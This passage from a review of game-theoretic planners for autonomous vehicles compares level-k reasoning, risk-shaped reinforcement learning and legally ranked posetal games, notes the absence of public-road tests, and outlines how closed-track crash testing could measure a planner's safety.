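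This avoids the confusion between the front and rear merges if every car uses the same goal and the same set of possible movements. The proof covers only the one-second movements in that set, and the cars follow a plan computed once at the start. It does not ensure that a human driver will follow the plan, and Engle and colleagues leave open how to persuade other drivers to do so. Computation can also be slow. One two-car problem on an open map took 4.7 seconds, and a three-car problem on a racetrack took almost nine minutes.

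*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) returns to reasoning in levels. Its learned model predicts the next state of the traffic and its danger, using each level's predictions as input for the next level. Several versions of the model make separate predictions, and the planner treats disagreement among them as a sign of risk. When uncertainty is high, the planner keeps a larger distance from other cars. It also looks fewer steps ahead, because errors build up in long predictions, which is a reason not to always use a look-ahead as long as Ford's.

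Hu and colleagues report that their method had fewer collisions than other leading methods and human drivers, but their safety rule limits only the average risk. A limit of 0.05 would allow one situation with a risk of 1, the highest possible, if 19 others had no risk. The learned model also estimates the risk values, and it may be wrong in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Another approach changes how planners rank their objectives. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) ranks avoiding collisions strictly above other objectives, so no gain in speed can make up for a predicted collision. It leaves some lower-ranked rules unordered where the law does not say which matters more. Its planners can also coordinate without revealing their private objectives, whereas earlier planners of this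 kind assumed that everyone's preferences were known.

They applied the method to ships, in seven encounters involving two to four vessels. The maritime rules can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another, so some violations are unavoidable. Using the method, they could show that every violation in the chosen plans either resulted from such a conflict or concerned a rule that no available action could satisfy.

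Strictly ranking safety above speed prevents a planner from trading one for the other, but the planner still has to predict what other drivers will do. In the Go/Yield example, a driver who put avoiding even the smallest chance of a collision above avoiding any delay would go only if the other driver was certain to yield, so two such drivers could wait for ever. Any planner that moves in human traffic has to accept some uncertainty about what other people will do, so a useful safety guarantee has to state which of their behaviour it covers.

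### From simulation to the road

There appears to be no published test of a level-k planner in a full-sized car on a public road. The planners of Tian and colleagues, Sankar and Han, and Eganov all drove simulated cars. The closest thing to a test with people was the roundabout experiment, in which seven participants used a keyboard. It is unclear whether any operating driverless service uses level-k reasoning. There are no published examples, but companies do not have to publish how their planners work.

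Physical tests of related planners have used small vehicles. Mai and colleagues sent three wheeled robots across a model intersection, two turning and one going straight. One of the turning robots moved outwards to let the robot going straight pass, and no two came closer than 40 centimetres, compared with a collision threshold of 30. The result was the same when a fourth robot drove at a safe distance from the others. The robots ran the planner on board in real time, but unlike human drivers, they shared information about their positions and all used the same method.

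Answering Ford's question about accidents through ordinary driving would be slow. Researchers would need about 30,000 encounters without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a planner crashes in fewer than one in 10,000. They could examine the most dangerous case sooner on a closed test track. A trained driver could approach the crossing cautiously, so that the automated car predicted the driver would yield, and then speed up. Repeating this at different distances, with a soft dummy car replacing the driver's car for the closest encounters, would show how late the planner can correct its prediction and still stop.
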